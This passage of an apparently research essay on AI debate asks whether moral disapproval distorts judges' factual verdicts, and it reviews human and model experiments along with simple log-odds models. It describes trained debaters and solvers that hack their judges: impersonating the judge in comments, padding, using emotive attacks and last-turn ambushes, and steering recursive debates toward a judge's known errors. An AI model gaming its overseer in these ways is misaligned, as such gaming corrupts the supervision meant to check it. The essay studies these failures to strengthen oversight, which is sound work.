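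To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues put a general view of the subject into the model's instructions. This worked before the debate, when Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13.1% of the time with the mistaken view in its instructions. After it read the debate, its accuracy fell to 8.1%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Reading both sides therefore strengthened the mistake in two of these models, whereas it had the opposite effect on people.

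These figures may reflect instruction-following more than belief. The model had to respond authentically from its assigned point of view, but also revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could find these instructions hard to reconcile. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may be following the instruction to respond from its assigned view.

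Rahman and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about role-play. They had GPT-4o judge the same COVID-19 debates as the human participants, and gave it each person's age, politics, religion and beliefs about the virus. Its verdicts matched that person's 66.1% of the time with these details and 67.9% without them, so the details didn't improve the imitation in debates. The role-playing judges were also more accurate than the people they imitated, at 78.5% when the debaters knew the details too. To learn how people opposed to embryo research would judge a debate, it is probably better to ask them than to have a model play their role.

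Models that share an error can still hold it after discussion. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those with the correct general view abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the mistaken view adopted it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the group to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of seven that mixed models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The experiment didn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

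None of this shows whether morality affects a model's factual judgements. Nie and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that, though not in debate. They collected stories from cognitive science papers, of the kind that Alicke and Knobe used, and compared language models' causal and moral judgements with people's. The models of the time weighed the details of the stories differently from people. But agreement with people is an awkward standard here, because people's factual judgements may themselves be affected by morality. If learning that John was hiding cocaine makes people more likely to say he caused the crash, a model that matches them perfectly will be influenced by the cocaine too.

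### Debates about moral questions

The first major debate experiment on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), studied the debaters. It began with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas and the rest matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four language models each question five times, then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after the rewording.

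These answers showed fairly stable moral preferences. For example, the models chose obeying the law whenever it conflicted with keeping a promise. A model used as a judge could therefore have moral leanings consistent enough to affect its verdicts on facts in a predictable direction. The experiment didn't test whether such leanings do affect verdicts.

The researchers then let the models choose a side. Before choosing, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. In one case, a model that prioritised doing one's duty over retribution read about a vindictive judge inclined to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that the described judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't play this character and was instructed to be objective.

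Models won more often when they defended the position they had originally held. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told any of this, it preferred those that went against the debater's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. In this experiment, argument quality and persuasiveness evidently differed, at least for model judges. The judge also favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing when that debater could read the other's argument before replying.

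The most relevant result for judges is that debate seldom changed the verdict. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran each question many times with different debaters. In simultaneous debates, where neither side sees the other's argument before writing its own, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. They take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced the verdicts. That is plausible, but some of the dilemmas were designed to have one clearly better option, which even an unprejudiced judge would keep choosing.

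The experiment can't show whether the judge mixed factual and moral questions, because the judge answered only the moral one. Suppose a judge rules against breaking a promise in order to save a stranger. The ruling might rest on the value of promises or on doubt that the stranger could be saved. Researchers would need to ask the judge separately about the stranger's chances to tell which.

### Why nobody has measured mixing in a debate

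Carro and colleagues write that the field relies on questions with a right answer, and they list only that 2025 experiment as an exception. None of the debate experiments they describe varies how morally acceptable something is while holding the facts about it fixed.

Judges' accuracy is hard to measure when a question has no right answer to score against, which is common on subjects where people have strong opinions. Carro and colleagues plan a separate paper on subjective questions, using measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

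This explains why Carro and colleagues didn't ask judges whether embryo models are acceptable and then mark the answers. Researchers could still ask that question without marking the answers. Whether scientists can grow embryo models has a right answer whatever the judge thinks of the research, so researchers could score the factual verdict and record the moral view alongside it. They could also describe the same technique in two ways, one more objectionable than the other. Carro and colleagues did neither, since their experiment was about factual beliefs.

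Comparing subjects within the dataset would not fill the gap. Embryo models and mirror life are more morally charged than exascale supercomputers, but people may also know less about them, and the false statements about them may be more convincing. The 92 judges in the main debate condition were also spread over ten subjects, or about nine people each, so even a large difference between two subjects could be due to chance.

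The form of the question would also have hidden some kinds of mixing. Judges chose between two complete statements, for example that Hanna works on embryo models or that Hanna works on genetic disorders. Neither statement contains a "can" that a judge could read as "may", so question substitution is unlikely. A threshold shift is also less likely, because a judge who must choose one of two statements can't hold out for more proof before accepting either, as a judge can when the only question is whether a claim is established. Because it limits mixing, this format could be useful in practice, but the results are uninformative about judges who answer yes or no.

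One item in the dataset brings permission and possibility together, apparently by accident. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false one is that the government paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In a debate that Carro and colleagues reproduce, the debater on the false side argues that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This is a bad inference from what is possible to what the law can forbid, since many countries ban human reproductive cloning although nobody is known to have done it. But a judge who vaguely remembers that airliners "couldn't" fly supersonically over America might find it convincing, because that memory fits a ban and a technical failure equally well.

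### Prior belief and moral disapproval

These experiments show that a judge's prior beliefs affect the verdict. People with a mistaken general view of a technology were less accurate than others both before and after a debate, and people who expected an AI to be right often accepted its wrong answers. This is evidence of prior-belief bias. It would be evidence that judges mix factual and moral questions only if a moral view produced the belief or changed how the judge weighed the arguments, and the researchers didn't measure judges' moral views.

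Some of the bias towards the model's answer in Recchia and colleagues' experiment was reasonable, because people who leaned that way were using accurate information about how often the model was right.

How far the results apply to moral disapproval depends on when the disapproval affects the judge. It may act before the debate, for example by leading someone to avoid reading about embryo research and so to assume that it has failed. This is an ordinary false belief, and debate might correct it about as often as it corrected false beliefs about supersonic aircraft. Disapproval may instead affect how the judge reads each argument, as Liu and Ditto's results on the death penalty suggest it can. The judge would then discount each new piece of evidence, and three more rounds of good evidence from the debater who is right might make little difference.

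## How mixed verdicts change who wins and what debaters learn

If disapproval makes a claim seem less likely to a judge, the debater arguing against that claim has an advantage. Strong evidence can overcome this advantage in a single debate, but in training it recurs in every debate on a subject the judge dislikes, and debaters earn rewards for arguments that exploit it. Debaters in training have already learned to exploit judges' weakness for long or emphatic text. Nobody has trained them against a judge with a known moral bias, so this concern is based on a simple model and on how debaters exploited other biases.

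### A head start in log-odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge's belief that scientists can make embryo models follows this rule:

log-odds of "possible" = prior + evidence + moral term.

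The moral term is zero for a judge whose moral views have no influence. If that judge starts with no leaning and hears evidence that favours "possible" by 4 to 1, the log-odds are 0 + 1.39, a probability of 80%. A moral term of −0.8 lowers the probability to about 64%. A term of −1.6 lowers it to about 45%, so a judge who votes for the likelier answer now votes "no". Disapproval that strong has the same effect as 5-to-1 evidence against the claim.

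| Evidence for "possible" | No moral term | Moral term of −0.8 | Moral term of −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 31% | 17% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% | 45% |
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |

A moral term of −0.8 in log-odds lowers the judge's probability for a claim by 19 percentage points when the evidence is even, but by only 5 when the evidence favors the claim 20 to 1. A bias that is constant in log-odds can therefore look like one that grows in close cases, so a developer who corrects for a bias measured on easy questions should probably work in log-odds.

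Disapproval might instead make the judge discount each piece of evidence. If each piece counted for half its weight in log-odds, evidence of 4 to 1 would count as 2 to 1, and an undecided judge would end up 67% confident in the claim. Discounting alone can't turn an undecided judge against a well-supported claim, but a judge who began by doubting the claim would need twice as much evidence to accept it.

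Nobody has measured how a moral term affects verdicts in a debate, but the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gives an idea of how much other influences matter. Its 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story, in which one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add, for example, needless jargon or logical fallacies, without changing the evidence in the story. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

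If the judges would otherwise have split evenly, 8.6 points is a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds, less than half the smaller moral term in the table. The comparison is rough because the 8.6 points measure a change in a group's votes, while the moral term measures how sure one judge is. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so a random sample of bad arguments would probably have had less effect. But training selects arguments in much the same way, since it rewards whatever sways the judge.

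### Why the wrong side would bring up morality

Suppose a debater arguing that embryo models are impossible has room for one more point. It can either attack the evidence or remind the judge what the research involves. Let the moral term equal −*k* × *s*, where *k* is how strongly the judge disapproves and *s*, between 0 and 1, is how much the judge is thinking about the moral issue. If *k* = 1.6 and *s* = 0.5, the moral term is −0.8, so a judge who sees evidence favoring possibility by 4 to 1 ends up 64% confident that embryo models are possible.

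The evidence is mostly sound, so a good rebuttal might only reduce its strength from 4:1 to 3:1. The judge drops to 57% and still votes "yes". A vivid reminder that raises *s* from 0.5 to 1 takes the judge to 45% and wins the debate. The reminder is also harder to answer because it may contain nothing false. The other debater can respond to the rebuttal by showing what it got wrong, which repairs the evidence.

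This advantage depends on the judge. If the judge barely minds the research (*k* = 0.2), the same reminder shifts the log-odds by only 0.1, while the rebuttal shifts them by 0.29, so the debater should stick to the facts. The debater doesn't need to calculate this, because if the judge stays the same throughout training, the debater will learn by trial and error which kind of argument earns more reward.

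A moral appeal can also raise a debater's reward without reversing the verdict. Kenton and colleagues set each debater's reward to its share of the judge's eight votes. If the votes were proportional to the judge's probabilities, a fall from 80% to 64% for the opposing answer would raise the average reward for arguing "impossible" from 0.20 to 0.36. The debater would still lose most of the votes, but it would learn that bringing up morality helps.

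Training would also teach honest debaters to make moral appeals. When a technique the judge dislikes doesn't work, a moral appeal helps the debater who truthfully says so. Both sides would then raise morality whenever it favours their answer, so the judge couldn't use the appeal to tell who is right.

### What a single verdict hides

The debaters may instead argue about whether scientists *should* make embryo models. If "yes" requires the work to be both possible and acceptable, those two conditions can combine in four ways.

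| Is it possible? | Is it acceptable? | Should they do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

A "yes" settles both questions, but a "no" leaves three combinations of answers open. Identifying one of four equally likely combinations takes two bits of information, but a single verdict supplies only about 0.81 bits on average.

The missing information matters in training because the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose the debater for "no" argues that the technique doesn't work, which is false, and also that it is wrong. The judge rejects the first argument, accepts the second and votes "no". The debater gets the full reward despite its false claim, and its opponent gets nothing for refuting it. After enough debates like this, the debater may keep denying that disapproved techniques work, because the denials don't reduce its reward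 and occasionally persuade a judge. If developers later use the same system without a debate, someone who asks it whether embryo models exist could get the false answer.

A purely factual verdict can also reward bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a solver in their experiments can earn its reward by reaching a correct answer through flawed steps. But the answer it learns to give is still correct. The false claim about embryo models, by contrast, is a wrong answer to a question that somebody may ask.

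Combining questions may also change the answer to each one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked language models whether a response broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a longer set of rules that included it. In one example, a chatbot reassures a parent about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old and doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violations when it checked the whole set. The inconsistencies were almost always lenient in this way, and all the models became less consistent as the set grew. The experiment shows that a model's verdict on a set of rules can differ from its verdicts on the individual rules, but these were rules of conduct, so it doesn't show that adding a moral question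 would change a factual answer.

### Steering a recursive debate

Debate is supposed to let a judge supervise arguments that are too long to check in full. In a recursive debate, one debater breaks its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to contest, and they repeat this until they reach something the judge can settle directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a rule for deciding the larger claims: a claim is correct if all the subclaims supporting it are correct. If every claim splits into *q* subclaims and the argument is *d* levels deep, checking everything at the bottom takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> judgements. With four subclaims per claim and three levels, that is 64 judgements, while a debate that follows one path needs only one.

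This saving gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the path. Suppose the case for embryo models has 50 subclaims at the bottom, all of them true, and disapproval would make the judge wrongly reject 2% of subclaims like these. One might be that the structures closely resemble real embryos, which a judge who finds the resemblance disturbing could be slow to accept. If the errors are independent, the probability that the 50 subclaims include at least one of them is

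1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64.

An opponent who can find a subclaim the judge gets wrong will contest it, and the whole case then fails. A judge who is right about 98% of subclaims could therefore get the verdict wrong in 64% of such debates.

Random errors are much less dangerous than errors caused by moral disapproval. If the judge slipped at random on 2% of subclaims, say from tiredness, the opponent couldn't predict where, and contesting any one subclaim would succeed 2% of the time. A majority vote of three judges who slip independently would cut that to about 0.1%, but voting wouldn't help if all three shared the same disapproval, because they would all reject the same subclaim.

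The 64% figure assumes that moral errors are independent, but they probably cluster by subject. If they all fell in a tenth of debates, those debates would average ten moral errors each and the rest would have none. A developer could then rely on verdicts about nuclear fusion, for example, but would have very little reason to rely on verdicts about embryos.

But debaters write the subclaims themselves, so they may be able to create an error that would rarely come up by chance. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and argued that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater can reach. By that standard, a protocol can fail even when the judge is wrong about few subclaims, if a debater can steer towards one of them. They think juries of varied judges might reduce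 the risk. Carro and colleagues' own tests of juries used fixed statements that debaters couldn't choose, so they point out that the results describe average claims and leave the worst case untested.

A judge's moral bias could easily be confused with another known weakness of recursive debate, in which a dishonest debater breaks a question into subclaims so tangled that its opponent can't find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) set out to solve that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. With a biased judge, the honest debater may lose without any such tangling, even if it knows exactly which subclaim is in dispute and has excellent evidence for it.

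### When the honest debater can answer back

The natural reply is that the honest debater can point out the bias. For example, it might say that the question is whether scientists can grow embryo models, but its opponent has spent a whole turn arguing about whether they should. If debaters can expose other bad arguments, they should be able to expose this one.

In the model, the reply can succeed by removing only part of the bias. If the evidence favors "yes" by 4 to 1, the judge votes "yes" as long as the moral term is closer to zero than −1.39, so a term of −1.6 needs to shrink by only about an eighth. If the evidence favors "yes" by 2 to 1, the same term has to shrink by more than half. The reply therefore works best for a debater with a strong factual case.

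Telling a judge to ignore the moral issue can also backfire, because it draws attention to the issue, which raises *s* in the model. A dishonest debater can also accuse a fair judge of moral bias: "You only doubt this technique because you dislike it." A judge who gave in to every such complaint would too readily believe in techniques that don't work.

So the judge needs some way to check the complaint, but experiments on ordinary errors suggest that judges don't always check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge the answer. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims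 to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge verified much less and took the criticism as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

For a moral bias, the first condition means the honest debater must be better than the judge at noticing when disapproval is affecting the verdict. The second means the judge must test the accusation, for example by asking whether the same evidence would be convincing if it were about kidney tissue. There is also a third condition, which doesn't arise with programming problems. The judge must regard the influence as a mistake, and many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants did not.

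Irving and Askell raised a more general doubt about relying on the honest debater. They thought debate might amplify judges' ability, making strong judges better and weak judges worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a minimum level of ability that judges must reach before debate is useful. As a toy example, suppose a debate has five exchanges and the judge votes for whoever wins most of them. A judge who recognises the better argument 60% of the time will reach the right verdict 68% of the time. A judge who recognises it only 40% of the time will reach the right verdict 32% of the time, and adding more exchanges lowers that figure further.

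Irving and Askell's argument is about how well people reason, but moral disapproval could put the same person above the threshold on one subject and below it on another. Someone who follows a debate about fusion well might find the worse argument more convincing most of the time in a debate about embryo research. Hiring the judges who do best on neutral questions would not screen out this problem.

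Carro and colleagues' language models behaved much like the amplifier. In panels of three copies of one model, reading a debate entrenched the mistaken views that some judges' instructions gave them, and raised the accuracy of judges with correct views from 91% to 97%. People with mistaken views became more accurate after a debate, so an ordinary false belief evidently doesn't put a human judge below the threshold, but it is unknown whether a moral objection does.

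### What debaters have learned in training

The first attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first improvement, of about 4%, after training models to win debates about reading passages. In 2026, two groups trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge and reached different conclusions.

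Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the solver sent its solution to the judge without a critic replying. The baseline solver soon learned to hack the judge by writing comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

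With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a solver rewarded using the true answers. The gain over the baseline is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas in the baseline it fell. That is more useful, because a developer without true answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

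In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, and because the judge favoured length, it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. A word limit works against padding because a program can count words, but it would do little against moral appeals, which can be very short.

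The critic's instructions affected its behaviour less than its rewards did. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solution, but it learned the same nitpicking style with both. If moral appeals won votes, debaters might similarly learn to use them despite being told not to.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This makes it seem less likely that an honest debater could learn to talk a judge out of a bias, since convincing a judge of the truth was hard to learn even in mathematics.

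The other group, Wells and colleagues, also found that training made solutions more accurate, but as training continued, their critic learned to hack the judge by attacking correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. The judge rejected more and more of them. In one version of the protocol, the critic learned to agree with the solution and then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. An honest debater in the solver's position would have no chance to point out a bias. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason. They also found that a rebuttal from the solver helped when the judge was especially weak.

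None of these experiments isolates the effect of moral content. The debaters argued about mathematics or reading passages. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a recursive protocol and also chose tasks with checkable answers. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision. A moral bias about a factual question involves both. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

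A moral bias may also do more harm than the hacking seen in mathematics. Wells and colleagues' solver kept improving even though the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. One likely explanation is that harsh criticism takes votes from right and wrong solutions alike, so a right one can still come out ahead. Disapproval of embryo research, by contrast, moves votes from "possible" to "impossible". With evidence of 4 to 1 and a moral term of −0.8, "possible" still gets most of the votes, and a system in training would learn to give the right answer but also to use moral appeals. With a term of −1.6, it would learn the wrong answer, that embryo models can't be made.

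## When a factual verdict properly depends on values

The funding agency has a good reason to want near certainty before it relies on embryo models. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how far such reasons extend. When a debate judge has to name a winner, someone must likewise decide how much evidence is enough. Values also belong in the verdict when the question contains a partly evaluative word like "harmful". Neither case gives a judge a reason to change their estimate of how probable a claim is.

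### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

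Rudner's opponents agreed that real scientists have prejudices, but said that an ideal scientist would keep them out of the work. Rudner argued that even an unprejudiced scientist needs a cut-off for how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis.

The cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pb*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to

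*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If wrongly accepting a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a 90% probability that it is true. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two judges who agree that a claim is 70% likely can therefore give opposite verdicts because they weigh the errors differently.

A judge can easily consider the harm from only one of two possible errors. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which machine-learning models poorly predicted how people's lives would turn out. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to help people more effectively. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that don't work. A judge who worried only about the waste would demand too much evidence before accepting that prediction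 is possible.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child should demand more certainty than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but the claim doesn't specify who will use the vaccine. Accepting it may endanger the child, and rejecting it may needlessly stop the vet. The strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

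The same problem arises with embryo models. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that these models can replace donated embryos in research. The costs in this table are invented.

| Use of the verdict | Cost of a wrong "yes" to a wrong "no" | Threshold | Verdict at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run rewards the debater with the right answer | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes |
| An agency would stop funding research on donated embryos | 9 to 1 | 90% | No |
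| A committee wants to draft rules before laboratories switch | 1 to 4 | 20% | Yes |

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's solution. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including that one, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

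Rudner's objection has limited practical force. If a judge reports 70% when the evidence supports 72%, the mistake affects only someone whose threshold lies between the two.

Douglas argues more broadly in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) that scientists should be held responsible, as other people are, for considering the consequences of error whenever there is a significant chance of one. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes this argument in a discussion of cold fusion. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

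This principle also seems to apply to decisions an expert makes before there is any probability to report, such as whether an unclear microscope image shows a structure like the one in a real embryo. A doctor or funder who receives only the final probability can't undo that decision.

An expert may also have to report their confidence in a cruder form than a number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts the criticisms of Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion, partly by generalising his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results. An adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" faces a smaller version of Rudner's decision.

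### A judge who has to name a winner

A debate judge who must pick a side is in the position Rudner described. The judge can use Jeffrey's solution only if the protocol allows reporting a probability. Otherwise the judge needs a threshold, which should depend on how bad each kind of error would be for whoever will use the verdict. If only the funding agency will use it, the judge should rely on the agency's own assessment of those errors, which the agency would have to supply.

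In a training run, Jeffrey's argument supports a 50% threshold for "yes". The trained system will later answer questions for many people with different amounts at stake, just as a vaccine might go to children or monkeys. If the judge demanded 90% certainty for every "yes", the system would learn to answer "no" about things that are 70% likely, which would be the wrong answer for a user who needed only the likelier one.

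Taking several votes from a judge doesn't necessarily reveal how likely it thinks a claim is. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one judge model voted eight times. If it thought a claim was 70% likely each time but required 90% to vote for it, all eight votes would go against the claim, and the claim's vote share would be zero.

### When the stakes change the estimate

The threshold formula treats probability and harm as separate quantities, but people don't always keep them separate. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested whether an event seems more likely when its consequences are worse. Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells representing apple trees, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Some read that the bad apples were sour, and others that they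 were fatally poisonous. Both groups saw the same grids, but people gave higher estimates for the poisonous apples. The difference was small, but it recurred in two further experiments.

The researchers then kept the apples poisonous and varied whether the farmer could still protect his daughter. Some participants read that he could not. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except when nearly all the trees were poisonous.

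In another experiment, people estimated the chance that debris from military training flights would hit land instead of a river. When the air force was still choosing a site, people gave higher estimates if the land was a populated town than if it was wasteland. They did not do so when the air force had no alternative site. This evidence is weaker, because the overall interaction between severity (town or wasteland) and control (whether the air force had a choice) was not statistically significant.

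Harris and colleagues explain the pattern by the consequences of error. If the farmer's estimate is too low, his daughter may die, and if it is too high, he builds a fence he didn't need. People therefore lean towards the safer mistake, but only when a decision depends on the estimate. On this account, a bad outcome doesn't seem more likely just because it is bad. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed instead that people misinterpret their own arousal when they judge how likely something is. De Molière and Harris failed to replicate those results in 2016.

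The orchard results are hard to classify as either a belief shift or a threshold shift. The estimates changed, as they would in a belief shift, but the apparent reason was the cost of error, which should affect only the threshold. Participants may have believed that the grid contained more poisonous trees, or they may have added a safety margin to the number they reported. Some indirect evidence suggests that costs can affect what people believe. In a bargaining experiment published by Bottom and Paese in 1999, buyers and sellers of a used truck estimated the other side's limit. Their estimates were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them. Some participants still believed their estimates after hearing the real figure, and concluded that the other person was lying.

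Verdicts alone can't separate the two shifts, even over thousands of debates. In the log-odds model, a judge with a moral term of −1.6 and a threshold of 50% says "yes" when the evidence favours a claim by more than about 5 to 1, and so does a judge with no moral term and a threshold of 83%. The two judges therefore give the same verdict in every debate.

With evidence of 4 to 1, the first judge would report a probability of 45% and the second 80%. But if the second judge behaved like the people in the orchard experiments, the reported figure might already include some caution. In that case, a developer who then applied a strict threshold would be allowing for the consequences of a mistake twice.

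A better test would follow the farmer's fence example and vary whether anything depends on the answer. If the difference disappears when nothing depends on it, the consequences of a mistake are the more likely cause. In *No Child Left Alone*, for example, no decision depended on the ratings, yet people still thought a child was in more danger when the mother had left on purpose. Moral disapproval therefore explains those ratings better than caution does.

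Caution can also make a judge too quick to believe a claim. A judge who fears mirror life may accept too readily that someone could make it, because missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. Disapproval can have the opposite effect, so a judge who dislikes embryo research may be slow to believe that it works.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Someone who calls a punishment cruel is saying that it causes suffering and condemning it. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty "thick". "Safe" and "harmful" are similar, since something is safe if its risks are low enough to accept, and harmful if it makes someone worse off in a way that matters. A judge who uses values to decide whether these words apply is answering the question as asked.

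Even "normal" is partly evaluative. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe found that the amount of television per day that people consider normal lies between the amounts they consider average and ideal. Tobia (2018) used the same method to study "reasonable", a word that jurors often have to apply. Forty-eight people said what amount would be reasonable for each of 20 things, such as the number of books to read in a year. For 17 of them, the mean answer fell between the average and ideal amounts that Bear and Knobe's participants had given. The average and ideal amounts also both helped predict the answers of another 59 people, who imagined they were jurors.

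These comparisons of group means don't prove that each person blends the two standards. If half the participants had named the average amount and half the ideal, the mean would also have fallen in between. But in Gulf News' *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe write that people can sometimes separate the average from the ideal but more often combine them in one judgement. They warn that outrageous behaviour can come to seem less bad just by becoming common.

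Researchers disagree about how much "reasonable" is descriptive and how much it is evaluative. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries and concluded that the concept has a shared core. Baumgartner and Kneer studied how people use the word in writing and found that it is mostly evaluative. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), asked people to imagine a reasonable person in a defendant's situation and found that they mostly kept the features of the defendant that others had rated as normal. If "normal" is also partly evaluative, values could affect judgements of reasonableness through that word too.

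Removing bias from a judge would not remove the values from a word like "reasonable". Tobia (2026) argues in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that even after successful debiasing, the word would still combine what people do with what they should do.

### Dividing "is this output harmful?"

Suppose a chatbot tells a teenager how to fast for three days, and a judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes risk analysis from risk evaluation, which compares the results of the analysis with criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the analysis, the judge would estimate how many teenagers would follow the advice and how many of them would faint. In the evaluation, the judge would decide whether that number is too high, given that some would have fasted anyway and might do it more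 safely with advice.

According to the same paper, guidance and rules for advanced AI, including the EU's code of practice, call for a safety margin when applying such criteria, but companies often leave it out. A margin that an evaluator adds openly serves the same purpose as the caution in the orchard estimates, but anyone can see its size and remove it.

The division works for fainting because everyone agrees that fainting is bad. Suppose the chatbot instead makes a joke about a reader's religion. Two judges could agree that 30% of believers would feel hurt and still disagree about whether hurt feelings are a harm. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a definition in which risk concerns consequences for "something that humans value", so someone has to decide which effects count as harms before a judge can estimate how likely they are. That decision depends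 on values, as does the later decision about whether the risk is acceptable, and only the estimate is factual.

If a developer fixes the list of harms in advance, judges can miss harms that aren't on it. A judge given a list of injury, illness and financial loss will find no harm in a chatbot that persuades a lonely person to stop seeing friends, while a judge asked only whether the output was harmful might notice the problem. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, doubt that a list could replace a thick concept, because a person who didn't share the point of view behind a word like "cruel" couldn't tell which new cases it covers.

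But the open question's flexible wording makes it easy to find more harm in offensive behaviour, as Sood and Darley's participants did when the law required harm for punishment. When an output's dangers are familiar, the list probably misses little and makes the estimate easier to check, but a judge who used only the list could miss the most important effect of an output with unfamiliar dangers.

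### Moral encroachment

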